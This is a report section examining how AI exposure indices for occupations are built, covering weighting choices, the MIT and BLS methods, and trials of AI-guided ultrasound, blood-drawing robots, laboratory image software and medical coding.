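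### How much credit to give added software

The half credit in Eloundou's β is a choice, and changing it changes the results. If δ is the weight on tasks that need added software or image capabilities, an occupation's score is:

score = share of time in E1 + δ × share of time in E2 or E3

In an invented example, a technologist spends 65% of working time on unexposed tasks, 10% on directly exposed tasks, and 25% on tasks that AI could speed up only with added software or vision. A records specialist spends no time on unexposed tasks, 30% on directly exposed tasks, and 70% on tasks where AI would need added software or vision.

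| δ | Technologist | Records specialist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.65 | 0.425 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The records specialist scores about three times as high as the technologist whatever the weight δ. But the weight affects how many workers count as exposed, because researchers often count those in occupations above some threshold, such as 0.5. The records specialist passes 0.5 once δ exceeds about 0.29, while the technologist never reaches it. The weight can also change how occupations rank. A job with 45% of its time in E1 and the rest in E0 would always score 0.45, so it would rank above the records specialist at δ = 0 and below at δ = 0.5.

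In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) tested this on real occupations by having seven language models apply an updated version of the rubric to all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET. They then counted the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5. In one version they weighted each model's ratings to track the use of Claude; in another they weighted all seven equally.

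| δ | GPT-4's 2023 labels | MIT, equal weights | MIT, weights adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

With GPT-4's labels, raising δ from 0 to 1 multiplies the number of exposed workers by more than 13. The MIT ratings are less sensitive to δ because the newer models put far fewer tasks in the software-dependent class (12% to 24%, depending on the model). Mouchel and colleagues argue that evidence about AI cannot settle the right value of δ, because it depends on what the index is for. A government planning retraining for the next decade might reasonably give more weight to future software than one that wants to know who is using AI this year.

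The right weight (δ) for E2 tasks does depend on the purpose, but a single weight ignores whether the software for a task already exists, which differs between occupations. Hospitals can already buy software that assigns billing codes. A weight of 0.5 counts that task the same as one for which nobody has built a product, so it probably understates the exposure of medical coders relative to other workers with many E2 tasks.

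The label for coding is uncertain. Under the MIT rubric, a task is E1 if the AI system can speed it up enough when allowed to log in to the employer's records through an ordinary browser with the worker's password. Work that depends on special access to internal databases, or on strict compliance checks, is E2. Assigning the codes for a chest X-ray could be E1 or E2, depending on how the hospital stores its records. Reading a scanned paper file could be E3, because the rubric lists text extraction from scanned documents as an image task.

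### Other choices in the MIT index

Even with δ fixed at 0.5, the MIT team got very different totals from the same seven models. When the team gave the models only the task and a description of the occupation, and weighted all seven equally, 69.0 million workers were in occupations above the threshold. The total fell to 39.0 million when the team added news and research passages about AI and survey data on working conditions, and had the models split each task into steps and label it by the step that takes the most time. Adjusting the models' weights to Claude use then lowered the total to 30.1 million.

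That last adjustment has a known bias. About 92% of the tasks in the data had no recorded Claude use under Anthropic's definition, so the procedure favored whichever model gave the lowest ratings, and one model received half the total weight. Claude's users also do a lot of computer and office work, so the adjustment will tend to lower the scores of jobs they don't hold, whether or not AI could help there. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the version with equal weights for describing what AI can do.

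The adjusted index raised scores for some document-based jobs and lowered them for jobs that involve being with people. Paralegals rose from 0.53 under GPT-4's labels to 0.86, while general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05. Healthcare practitioners had one of the largest drops of any occupational group. That group includes both radiologic technologists and medical records specialists in the official classification, so its average is a poor guide to either occupation's score. Scores for office and administrative support also fell sharply, so records specialists would not necessarily rise as paralegals did.

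Some evidence suggests that the new MIT ratings are better than the 2023 labels. Among tasks that the 2023 labels rate as feasible for AI, the MIT ratings better distinguish the tasks people bring to Claude from the ones they don't. They score between 0.64 and 0.67 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the 2023 labels score 0.54. But no group of workers or outside experts has checked the MIT ratings, and the seven models that produced them are much smaller than the leading AI systems whose abilities they rated.

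### The four categories from the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) used Felten's scores, and later Eloundou's, to choose which occupations to study for its employment projections, according to a BLS presentation. Then, in August 2026, BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) introduced separate AI exposure categories, which compare occupations with each other.

The method page, BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, names five sources. Three are theoretical: the Felten index, Eloundou's scores, and a set by Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo apply Eloundou's rubric. The other two are the usage measures from Anthropic and Microsoft. BLS combines them in four steps:

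1. It converts each source's scores to percentile ranks, meaning the share of occupations with a strictly lower score. Eloundou's team published six versions, so BLS ranks all six and takes the median.
2. It fills gaps with predictions from the other sources and from the occupation's broad group. It did this for 211 of 4,155 values, affecting 75 of the 831 occupations.
3. It gives each occupation two coordinates, the median of its three theoretical ranks and the median of its two usage ranks.
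4. A clustering algorithm, which groups points that lie close together, sorts the occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

Singulariki's ranks for radiologic technologists roughly illustrate the method. With a 33 from Felten and a 60 from Eloundou, the median of the three theoretical ranks would lie between 33 and 60, whatever Eisfeldt's rank is. The usage coordinate is the median of two ranks, so it would lie halfway between Microsoft's 31 and Anthropic's rank. If the occupation's Anthropic score were zero, its rank would also be zero, because no occupation could score lower, and the midpoint would be about 16. BLS's own ranks may differ, since it uses all six of Eloundou's versions and its own list of occupations. An occupation's category also depends on where all the other occupations lie, because their positions affect the boundaries.

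Using medians prevents one unusual source from determining an occupation's position, and the two coordinates separate what AI could do from what people ask it to do. This distinction is useful for medical records work. A coder may have highly exposed tasks but never use a chatbot, because the hospital's own software does the work or privacy rules keep patient records out of public tools.

The five sources are not fully independent, because three of them depend on Eloundou's rubric. Eisfeldt's team used the same rubric, and Anthropic's measure gives zero to any task with an Eloundou β below 0.5. Among the theoretical scores, Eloundou's and Eisfeldt's will often be close together, and when they are, the median stays near them even if Felten's rank is far away.

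Ranks also don't show how far apart occupations are. If every job became twice as exposed, no percentile would change. BLS therefore warns that "high" means high relative to other occupations. It adds that the categories don't predict employment, wages, productivity or how likely an employer is to adopt AI, and that they don't distinguish automating a task from helping a worker do it.

The data are old for such a fast-changing technology. The theoretical sources are based on AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier, and the usage sources may mostly reflect early adopters. Most sources cover language but not image or video generation. All five treat an occupation as a collection of independent parts, so they ignore bottleneck tasks and dependencies between tasks. This is an especially serious problem for jobs whose tasks are hard to separate, such as sonography.

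### Why physical work scores near zero

Physical tasks score low partly by definition. Raters using the MIT rubric picture a worker with a chatbot that can browse the web and use office software, plus a laptop with a camera and microphone. They must assume the AI has no physical sensors or machinery of its own. A task gets E0 if more than half of it is physical or requires being there in person, and operating machinery is one of the rubric's examples. Positioning a patient for a chest X-ray is therefore E0, regardless of what a machine in the X-ray room could do.

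Karpathy's *US Job Market Visualizer* uses a language model to score occupations from 0 to 10. Its prompt states that jobs requiring physical presence or manual skill have "a natural barrier to AI exposure." If the model gives technologists a low score, it has followed the prompt, so the score is not independent evidence that such a barrier exists.

Usage data can't fill this gap. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports that people rarely use Claude or ChatGPT for caring for others, which suggests that chatbots have little role in such work so far. But the data don't cover machines that lift or position patients, because using one doesn't produce a chatbot conversation.

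The rule about being there in person also applies to tasks that consist entirely of talking, such as a phlebotomist explaining to patients how the blood draw will work. GPT-4 labeled this task E1 in 2023. The MIT index later scored it zero, even though AI had become much more capable. The lower score is defensible if the phlebotomist has to give the explanation at the chair anyway, since a better script would save little time. But a clinic could send patients an interactive explanation before they arrive, and then the phlebotomist would have less to explain. Raters will miss this possibility if they consider only how a worker could do the task faster.

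Court reporters, who make a written record of what people say in court, dropped even further in the MIT index, from 0.96 to 0.21, because they work in a room with other people. Medical transcriptionists also turn speech into text, but they work from recordings, so the rule about presence gives no reason to lower their score.

Labeling each task by its slowest part can hide exposure too. Critical care nurses' task of documenting medical histories and assessment findings scores only 0.20 in the adjusted MIT index, although people use Claude for this kind of task. Of the 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use, that index rates 24% as unexposed, compared with 12% for the version with equal weights. Not all of these ratings are errors, because using AI for a task doesn't prove that it halves the time. Still, a technologist's task that includes some paperwork may score zero only because the paperwork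 isn't the slowest part.

Laboratory work fits these rubrics worst. A chatbot can't speed up loading or repairing an analyzer, so a rater should choose E0 for those tasks. But the analyzer already runs the test, and the E0 rating covers only the work that earlier automation left to people. Checking an implausible potassium result could be E1 if the figures are on the screen, or E2 if the AI needs the patient's earlier results from the laboratory's database.

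The effect of imaging AI on a technologist's exposure score depends on which task the software performs. Software that detects pneumonia should not change the score. Software that checks whether both lungs are in the frame could make part of the technologist's work E3, because the check depends on understanding an image. The rubric does not cover a scanner that uses a built-in camera to work out where the patient should lie and then moves the table, because raters have to ignore its sensors and motors. Felten's index includes image recognition, but its respondents considered general abilities, not equipment in a scanning room.

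Robotics needs its own measure. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric* describes plans for a separate robotics rubric, which implies that the machine-learning scores don't cover robotics. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, reaches a similar conclusion from working conditions. Across 754 US occupations, those with higher AI exposure had less hazardous, dirty or repetitive work. Much of that pattern shrank once Yu accounted for physical demands, required training and pay, and for Eloundou's measure the remaining link was no longer distinguishable from zero. The scores therefore largely separate desk jobs from physical ones. Yu cautions that workers in occupations with low scores may still face robots, scheduling software and other kinds of automation.

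Mouchel and colleagues also advise readers to treat a low score for a physical job on their index as a lack of documented uses, not as evidence that the job is safe. The news articles they gave the models came mostly from business and technology outlets, which report on AI in offices far more than on AI in physical work.

The technologist from the earlier example shows how much the definition matters. At δ = 0.5 the score was 0.225, with 65% of working time unexposed. Suppose positioning tasks take up 20% of the working day, and a hospital could buy equipment that halves the time spent on them. Under a rubric limited to chatbots, the score would still be 0.225. If raters allowed for such equipment and put those tasks in the class that needs added technology, the score would rise to 0.325, even though the job and the language model were the same.

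## Experiments on hands-on and patient-facing work

Rubrics built around chatbots rate physical tasks as unexposed by definition, so trials of actual equipment are needed to show whether those tasks can be automated. Such trials show that some can. Nurses with no ultrasound experience have produced usable images of the heart by following on-screen instructions, and a robot can now find a vein and draw blood by itself. The results are weaker for patients who are large or very ill, and there is little evidence about machines that reassure people.

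### The parts of producing a scan

Choosing the settings is the most automated step in producing a scan. For decades, X-ray units have been able to end an exposure once enough radiation has reached the detector, and CT scanners vary the dose with the thickness of the body. Planning software can now find anatomical landmarks on a quick first MRI scan and line up the main scan with them. In CT, it can mark where the scan should start and stop. The technologist checks the plan and corrects it if, for example, an old operation has changed the anatomy.

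Patient positioning for CT scans is only partly automated. Several manufacturers sell scanners with a depth camera above the table that measures the outline of the patient's body and calculates where the table should go. Accurate centering matters because lying a few centimeters off center may result in a noisier image or the wrong dose. Centering may take seconds, but the camera starts only once the patient is lying down. The technologist still has to do the rest, which can take minutes: help the patient out of a wheelchair, raise a stiff arm above the head, and keep the drip line from catching when the table moves.

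Software can also check image quality. Some X-ray units display a warning if part of a lung is outside the frame, and ultrasound software can rate the image continuously during the scan. The technologist still decides whether a flawed image is good enough for the physician's purpose, and accepting it may spare a patient in pain a second attempt.

Automation helps least when a patient is frightened. A video or chatbot can explain an MRI scan beforehand, and software can reduce the blur from small movements, but if the patient panics inside the scanner, someone has to stop the scan and go in.

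### How software guides the hand

Sonographers train for at least two years, partly to learn how to tell from a poor image which way to slide or tilt the probe. Guidance software gives that information to people without this training. *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning* (Kumar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) tested one such system on new users. The system analyzes 15 to 30 images a second and identifies which standard view of the heart is on the screen, how the operator should move or rotate the probe, and how good the image is.

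HeartFocus, made by the French company DESKi, displays these corrections as a target. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) describes an on-screen oval that shows where the probe is and a white arrow that shows where it should be. The operator moves the probe until the two match, then holds still while the software records a clip. If no image is good enough for automatic recording, the operator can save the best one so far.

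Lung ultrasound requires a different method of guidance from heart ultrasound. Each standard view of the heart requires a precise probe angle, but software can infer the probe's position from the image because the heart has a complex three-dimensional shape. A lung examination instead surveys broad zones of the chest. *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues, 2025) evaluated software that divides the chest into eight zones and shows the operator roughly where to start in each. The software labels landmarks such as ribs and the diaphragm, displays a quality meter, and records automatically when the meter reaches the required level. If the meter hasn't reached that level after 60 seconds, the software offers to save the best clip.

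According to the supplement by Baloescu and colleagues, expert sonographers and physicians marked the anatomy on about 20,000 images from roughly 1,000 patients, and the developers trained the model on those labels. The software has taken over much of the judgment about where to move the probe next, but the operator still has to keep the probe in contact with the skin, find the gap between the ribs, and ask the patient to turn or breathe in.

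### Trials against experts

Akhil Narang and colleagues published the first large trial in 2021. After a short course, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used Caption Health's software to scan the hearts of 240 adults. A panel of expert cardiologists, who did not know who had done each scan, judged 98.8% of the nurses' scans adequate for assessing the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and for detecting fluid around the heart. Only 57.5% were adequate for judging the size of the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body.

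Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, warns against reading the 98.8% as proof that guided novices can replace sonographers. The panel judged whether images were adequate for a limited set of questions, and the trial did not test whether patients received the right diagnosis or fared better. The nurses also did a shorter examination than a sonographer normally does. These are serious limits on what the trial can show about the whole occupation, but they don't undermine its narrower finding that novices with software can do a physical task that once took long training.

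Trost and colleagues repeated the design with HeartFocus in New York and Bordeaux. Eight nurses each had half a day of training and up to nine practice patients, then scanned 30 patients. An experienced sonographer or cardiologist scanned the same 240 patients without guidance. Five cardiologists judged every scan by the nurses and the experts good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the size of the right ventricle, and whether there was significant fluid around the heart.

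The differences between the nurses and the experts appeared in harder views. The nurses' scans were good enough to judge the size of the inferior vena cava in 78% of patients, against 98% for the experts. In one view from the tip of the heart, the nurses got a usable clip from 82.5% of patients and the experts from 98%. DESKi paid for the trial and employed four of the authors. The reviewing cardiologists didn't know who had done each scan, which reduces the risk of favorable scoring.

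The recordings also indicate how much the nurses depended on the software. It saved about two-thirds of their clips automatically, and 99.7% of those were of diagnostic quality. The nurses had to decide for themselves when to record 11% of the clips, and only 40.5% of those were of diagnostic quality. These manual clips probably came from the hardest patients and views, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap still suggests that the nurses would have struggled to do the examination without guidance.

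Lung ultrasound produced similar results. At four clinical sites, Baloescu and colleagues had 176 adults with shortness of breath scanned twice, once by a health worker with AI guidance and once by an expert without it. Five readers who didn't know who had done each scan judged 98.3% of the guided scans to be of diagnostic quality. The 1.7 percentage point difference from the experts' scans was small enough to be due to chance.

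The 21 guided operators, described as nonexperts in the paper's title, included four physicians with previous lung ultrasound experience, who did 38 of the 176 scans. Twelve nurses, three medical assistants, a pharmacy technician and a phlebotomist did the other 138. The physicians' experience doesn't explain the 98.3% success rate. About three examinations failed, and even if the less experienced group did all three, it still succeeded in 135 of 138, or 98%. Those workers had 2.5 hours of supervised practice, and Baloescu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them better than the average novice.

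### Results outside large hospitals

In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026) tested Caption Health's AI-guided heart ultrasound software in two rural towns and four remote communities in Australia. Six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers scanned 181 patients after one day of hands-on training and some online study. A senior sonographer graded the images. The novices got adequate images from beside the breastbone in 72% of patients and from the tip of the heart in 55%. Only 81 patients (45%) had adequate images from both positions.

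This is far below the 98.8% from 2021, although the software came from the same company. The two figures are based on different definitions of success, so part of the gap comes from the scoring. Wright and colleagues suggest that their operators also had less exposure to cardiac imaging and less mentoring than hospital staff. No expert scanned the same patients in their study, so some scans may have failed because the patients were hard for anyone to scan.

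Operators may not simply improve with practice. In Wright and colleagues' main analysis, scans were more likely to succeed after an operator's first ten and when the operator was a physician. Both associations disappeared in an exploratory analysis that accounted for differences between individual operators. The study had ten operators, and primary care physicians did 61% of the scans, so it can't separate the effect of practice from personal ability.

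Two small experiments from Western Michigan University tested whether AI guidance helps people with little ultrasound experience. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users*, Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026) gave 14 beginners 20 minutes of teaching and asked them to find one view of the heart in three volunteers, with and without AI. Guidance nearly doubled the beginners' median time, from 75 to 136 seconds, and did not noticeably improve their images. It did help ten emergency medicine residents with two or three years of training, who got the correct imaging plane in 60% of attempts with AI and 37% without it. The second experiment, *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant...*, tested software that labels abdominal organs and grades the image.

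Lenning and colleagues suspect that their beginners lacked the hand control to follow the instructions. If so, operators still need some manual skill, which takes more than 20 minutes to learn. The large trials gave their novices several hours of training, which is far less than two years but may be enough to make the guidance useful.

### Who ends up with the skill

Kumar and colleagues tested whether AI guidance leaves the operator more skilled. They gave 38 hospital residents a portable ultrasound device for two weeks, half with AI guidance and half without. The residents then scanned a volunteer with another make of machine. Those who had practiced with guidance took a median of 152 seconds to capture five heart views, compared with 266 for the others, and their images scored higher. They had logged only about five uses each. Guidance appears to have taught them skills that they kept,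 but five residents dropped out and everyone scanned the same volunteer, so the result might not carry over to patients on a ward.

| Trial | Operators | People scanned | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues | 8 nurses | 240 | Experts without AI | 98.8% adequate for three basic questions about the heart |
| Trost and colleagues | 8 nurses | 240 | Experts without AI | 100% adequate for four basic questions |
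| Baloescu and colleagues | 21 health workers, 4 of them experienced | 176 | Experts without AI | 98.3% of lung examinations diagnostic |
| Wright and colleagues | 10 novices | 181 | None | 45% with adequate images from both parts of the chest |
| Lenning and colleagues | 14 beginners, 10 experienced residents | 3 volunteers | Same operators without AI | Beginners slower and no better; experienced residents better on one measure |
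| Kumar and colleagues | 38 residents | 1 volunteer | Residents who practiced without AI | Faster, better scans after two weeks |

The trials matter for sonographers even though a person still holds the probe. The scarce skill in ultrasound was knowing where to put the probe, and software can now supply enough of that skill for a nurse or medical assistant to do some examinations. An exposure score that rates probe handling as safe because it is physical would not capture this change. The change reallocates tasks between occupations, and it displaces sonographers if hospitals respond by employing fewer of them. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, it would also tend to lower sonographers' pay.

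Transferring scans to other staff saves money only if their lower pay makes up for their slower work. AuntMinnie's *AI guidance leads to better LUS image acquisition by novice users* reports that physicians in the lung trial took an average of 10.8 minutes per examination and the other health workers took 18. A phlebotomist's median pay is a little under half of a sonographer's, so a phlebotomist could take about 2.1 times as long before the labor cost more. However, 28 of the 37 operators in the three trials that used experts for comparison were nurses, and US registered nurses earn roughly as much as sonographers. A hospital that gives the scan to a slower nurse gets an answer sooner at the bedside but probably doesn't save on wages.

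The guided examinations also leave out much of what sonographers do. Wright and colleagues note that current guidance doesn't cover Doppler, which measures blood flow and is central to assessing heart valves. A novice who follows an on-screen target won't decide to extend the examination after noticing something unexpected. For these reasons, they recommend guided scans when no sonographer is available, or as a first check after which patients with abnormal findings are referred for a full scan.

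Their figures give a rough idea of how a first check would change demand for sonographers. Of every 100 patients, about 45 would have a complete guided scan. The researchers found abnormalities in 28% of all patients. If the share were the same among those 45, about 32 could avoid a full examination, and sonographers would see 68 patients instead of 100. But four of the six communities had no sonographer. Where few people were getting heart scans before, referring 68 of every 100 patients would create work for sonographers.

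Guidance can also improve sonographers' own work. *Real-time guidance by deep learning of experienced operators*, a 2023 study of 88 patients, found that sonographers who used guidance recorded more standardized views from the tip of the heart. A hospital could therefore buy the same software to improve its specialists' images or to let other staff do simple scans.

### Robots that hold the probe, and autonomous X-ray

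Robotic ultrasound would also remove the need for a person to hold the probe. Research groups have built robotic arms that map the body with a camera, press the probe against the skin with controlled force, and adjust its path according to the images. Most published tests have used models of the body or small groups of volunteers, so they are much weaker evidence than the trials with nurses. With other robotic arms, a sonographer still does the scan, but from another room.

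Autonomous X-ray is at an earlier stage. In March 2025, GE HealthCare and the chipmaker Nvidia announced that they would develop X-ray and ultrasound systems to automate patient placement, scanning and quality checks, using simulated environments to train and test them. The announcement included no results from patients. If such a system worked, it would take over the two tasks that O*NET respondents rate as most important to a radiologic technologist, positioning the patient and positioning the equipment. Patients who can stand at the detector and follow spoken instructions would be the easiest case, but a machine that can instruct them still can't lift a patient who has collapsed.

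### Drawing blood

A machine has now drawn blood in routine clinics, a task that requires guiding a needle into a target a few millimeters wide in a moving patient. In August 2026 the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, authorized the Aletta, made by the Dutch company Vitestro, as the first standalone robot to draw blood from the arm without hands-on help from an operator. It is for adults in outpatient settings, and one person trained in phlebotomy may oversee up to three machines.

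An FDA-approved blood-draw robot guides patients to place their own arm, and then the patient or the supervisor presses a button, according to Medical Design & Development's *FDA Approves World's First Robotic Blood Draw Device*. The robot uses near-infrared light and ultrasound to find a vein and tell it apart from an artery. Mayer (2026) reports in *FDA approves a blood-draw robot that can find a vein* that it then inserts the needle, changes the collection tubes, disposes of the needle and applies a bandage. A trained phlebotomist has to start each session and stay available in case something goes wrong.

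According to the laboratory magazine CLP, Vitestro's main trial enrolled 1,633 patients at three outpatient departments in the Netherlands, and the journal Clinical Chemistry published the results. In earlier company data from the same trial program, the first needle stick succeeded 95% of the time. In the magazine CAP Today, Albert compares this with about 92% for staff at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago. The device caused no injuries in the earlier data, and the median time from tourniquet to bandage was two and a half minutes.

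Comparing success rates per attempt favors the robot, because it doesn't attempt a draw when it can't find a suitable vein. epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026) reports that the robot matched trained phlebotomists on the draws it attempted, and that a person still handles everyone it screens out. Screening out a patient spares them a failed needle stick, but for staffing it counts as a failure because someone else has to do the draw. Counted that way, a robot that succeeds in 95% of attempts matches a 92% success rate among all patients only if it screens out no more than about 3% of them.

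A blood-drawing robot could still save a great deal of labor while falling short of that standard. If, hypothetically, it turned away 15 of every 100 patients and missed the vein in 4 of the other 85, a phlebotomist would draw blood from 19 people instead of 100. Supervising the robots would also take time, and a supervisor busy with a difficult vein may not be free when a robot needs attention. The phlebotomist would have fewer patients, but they would be harder to draw blood from on average, so the job would require more skill.

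A different robot had similar success at a hospital in Shanghai. *Intelligent blood collection robot*, a 2025 review, reports that the robot succeeded in 94.3% of punctures among 6,255 patients who had agreed to it. In a separate comparison with 154 volunteers, samples drawn by the robot and by hand differed slightly on 11 laboratory measures, but not enough to affect diagnosis.

Adoption of the Aletta, Vitestro's blood-drawing robot, is only beginning. It has been in limited release in Europe since regulators approved it there in 2024, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA's authorization set testing and labeling requirements that give later blood-drawing robots an easier route to the US market. Among the occupations covered here, the direct effect would be on laboratory technicians who draw blood as one of several duties, and their other duties would stay the same.

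### Patients who don't fit the standard position

Guided heart scans are harder to do on larger patients. In the rural Australian trial, people whose body surface area was 0.3 square meters greater, a typical difference between patients there, had roughly 40% lower odds of adequate images from the tip of the heart. Trost and colleagues reported no significant effect of weight, but their trial included only 50 patients with obesity and could easily have missed a real difference. In one of the harder views, the nurses got a usable clip from 74% of those patients, compared with 87% of patients in the lowest weight group. Body size seems to matter less for lung scans, since Baloescu and colleagues' patients had an average body mass index of 31, in the obese range.

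Emergency patients often can't take the standard position for imaging. A person with a suspected neck injury can't roll onto one side for a heart scan or stand for a chest X-ray, so the technologist has to work around the injury. The trials rarely tested such cases. Trost and colleagues did not recruit from emergency departments or intensive care. *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices*, a 2023 study of the ultrasound exam for internal bleeding after an accident, had its 30 operators scan ten healthy people.

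Wright and colleagues summarize one study that did involve severely ill patients. In a neurological intensive care unit, 42 staff did 184 guided heart scans after a ten-minute introduction. About half of their images from beside the breastbone could be interpreted, but only 28% of those in one view from the tip of the heart. The short training, and not only the patients' condition, probably contributed to these low rates. Even so, the scans led staff to change treatment in 37% of cases, which suggests that an incomplete image can be useful when the alternative is no image.

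Children and people with dementia are mostly absent from this research. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, a 2026 review, concludes that evidence for AI-assisted lung ultrasound in children is still limited and calls for multi-hospital trials before routine use. Trost's and Wright's trials excluded anyone who couldn't give informed consent, which rules out many people with advanced dementia. If a blood-drawing robot relies on patients to place their own arm, they must understand the instruction and keep still. Children and people with dementia take up a disproportionate share of a technologist's time, so success rates among cooperative adults will overstate the hours a hospital could save.

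### What patients accept

Most patients who have tried robotic blood drawing didn't mind it. Vitestro reports 98% acceptance, but that figure includes neutral patients. In Albert's breakdown, 89% found the procedure acceptable or very acceptable and 8% were neutral. About 85% said it hurt no more than an ordinary blood draw. In Shanghai, the robot caused less pain than manual collection.

These figures cover only people who had agreed to use the robot, for a procedure that lasts a few minutes with a trained person nearby. A patient who accepts a machine for a blood draw might not accept one for a long MRI scan in a narrow tube, or for an ultrasound after a suspected miscarriage. A person held the probe in every ultrasound trial described here, so none of them measured how much patients valued the sonographer's company or explanations.

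*Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a 2026 review of AI guidance for ultrasound, finds that most studies measure only whether experts consider the images adequate. By that measure, a nurse who takes twice as long and watches only the guidance arrow scores as well as a sonographer who gets the same image while talking the patient through the scan. If patients do want someone to explain the scan and notice when it hurts, clinics would have a reason to keep a person in the room, but that person could be a nurse or medical assistant instead of a sonographer.

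## Experiments on reading specimens, assigning codes and writing notes

Software can do much of the screen-based work in these jobs, but in most trials it produces a draft that a person then checks. The labor it saves therefore depends on how often the draft is right and how long the check takes. The largest savings are in laboratory image reading, where software can report some negative culture results without anyone looking at the plate. In coding, the savings range from nothing to almost half, and in note-writing they are usually about a minute per visit.

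### Blood cells

When an analyzer flags odd cells in a blood sample, laboratory staff examine a stained slide and count the types of white blood cell. A digital morphology analyzer photographs the cells, and its software sorts the pictures by texture, color and shape, according to *The Diagnostic Performance of the Cellavision DC-1 Digital Morphology Analyser*. The technologist checks the sorted pictures, moves any in the wrong group, and approves the count.

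Sorting software is most accurate on the most common cells. A review, *A critical analysis of CellaVision systems in the modern hematology laboratory*, cites a test in which the software correctly sorted 96% of neutrophils and lymphocytes, which make up most of the white cells in healthy blood, but only 66% of eosinophils and 62% of basophils. A healthy adult has very few basophils, so those mistakes hardly change the count, but in a patient with leukemia the diagnosis may depend on the unusual cells.

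*Evaluating AI in leukocyte classification* reports that AI systems still have difficulty classifying abnormal lymphocytes and immature cells. Experts using a microscope also disagree widely about how to classify white cells, so some of the software's apparent errors may involve cells with no agreed classification.

*Molecular Pathology, Artificial Intelligence, and New Technologies in Hematologic Diagnostics* reports that one system for photographing whole slides cut review time, especially when AI sorted the cells first. Staff still review the work, prepare and stain the slides or load the machine that does it, reject bad slides, and return to the microscope when the images leave them unsure.

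### Culture plates

Laboratory staff look for bacteria by spreading urine or material from a swab on plates of nutrient gel, keeping the plates warm, and checking them for colonies. In 2019, APAS Independence became the first AI plate reader to get FDA clearance. It sorts photographs of urine cultures into no growth, significant growth, and mixed or contaminated, according to *State-of-the-art in automated image-based species identification systems*.

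In *Comparison of the APAS Independence Automated Plate Reader System*, Chiu, Kuo and colleagues (2022) compared the system's readings of 1,519 urine specimens with their laboratory's manual readings. The two differed on growth in 72 specimens (4.7%). Human readers disagree with each other about as often. *Comparison of an Automated Plate Assessment System (APAS Independence)* cites a study in which panels of microbiologists disagreed on 1.5% to 5.5% of colony counts.

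PhenoMATRIX PLUS, from the Italian company Copan, can also release a negative result and have the plates thrown away without a technologist seeing them. *Evaluation of PhenoMATRIX® PLUS for the culture-based rectal screening* tested it on swabs from patients screened for drug-resistant bacteria, with five plates per swab. The software handled 48% of the 22,585 plates by itself. Technologists had to examine the rest, including some plates, about 8% of the total, that the software had marked positive only because traces of the sample were visible.

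Software replaced the human reader for those 48% of plates. This probably saved less than 48% of the hours, because a technologist can dismiss an empty plate in seconds, while a plate with growth may need further tests to identify the bacteria and find an antibiotic that works.

When few samples are positive, screening software can greatly reduce the number technologists examine, even if most of its positive results are false. *Evaluation of PhenoMATRIX and PhenoMATRIX PLUS for the screening of MRSA* found that all of the software's negative results for this drug-resistant bacterium were correct, but only 40% of its positive results were. An earlier study of 57,690 swabs had found MRSA in 2.4%. At these rates, 1,000 swabs would include 24 with MRSA, and the software would flag 60. Technologists would then examine those 60 swabs instead of all 1,000.

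Van der Walt, Naidu and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation of the BD urine culture application* that software could safely set aside urine cultures with little or no growth, but that it could mislabel organisms that look alike. Technologists therefore still read the plates that take the most skill and run the quality control that checks whether the software is reading plates correctly.

### Cervical cytology

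Cytologists, laboratory specialists who examine cells, search Pap test slides for signs of cervical cancer or precancerous changes. Automated imagers have helped since the 2000s by picking out the areas with the most worrying cells, according to *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening*. Hologic's Genius system, cleared by the FDA in 2024, scans the slide and collects pictures of suspicious cells in a gallery. The cytologist reviews the gallery on screen, and a pathologist can use it too.

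Reviewing a slide this way took 37 to 77 seconds, compared with 3 to 5 minutes on Hologic's microscope-based system, according to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*. That is at least 57% less time. In a validation study of 890 Pap tests, reviewers using the gallery detected 98.2% to 100% of the slides with atypical or more serious cells.

Review is quick because the software does the searching, which used to take most of the time. But if the software leaves an abnormal cell out of the gallery, the cytologist can't correct the omission. The study measured people and software working together, so it doesn't show that the software could screen slides alone. The review times exclude preparing and scanning the slide. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* describes a shortage of cytologists as one of the main constraints on these laboratories, so some laboratories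 could use the saved time to cover vacancies.

### How a coder gets from record to codes

Medical coders use two large sets of codes. ICD-10-CM, the US set for diagnoses and injuries, has more than 70,000 codes, and CPT, the set for procedures, has about 10,000. For each diagnosis, the coder looks up the term in an alphabetical index, checks the candidate code in the full list, which has its own instructions, and applies the official guidelines. The coder must also leave out conditions that didn't affect the patient's care.

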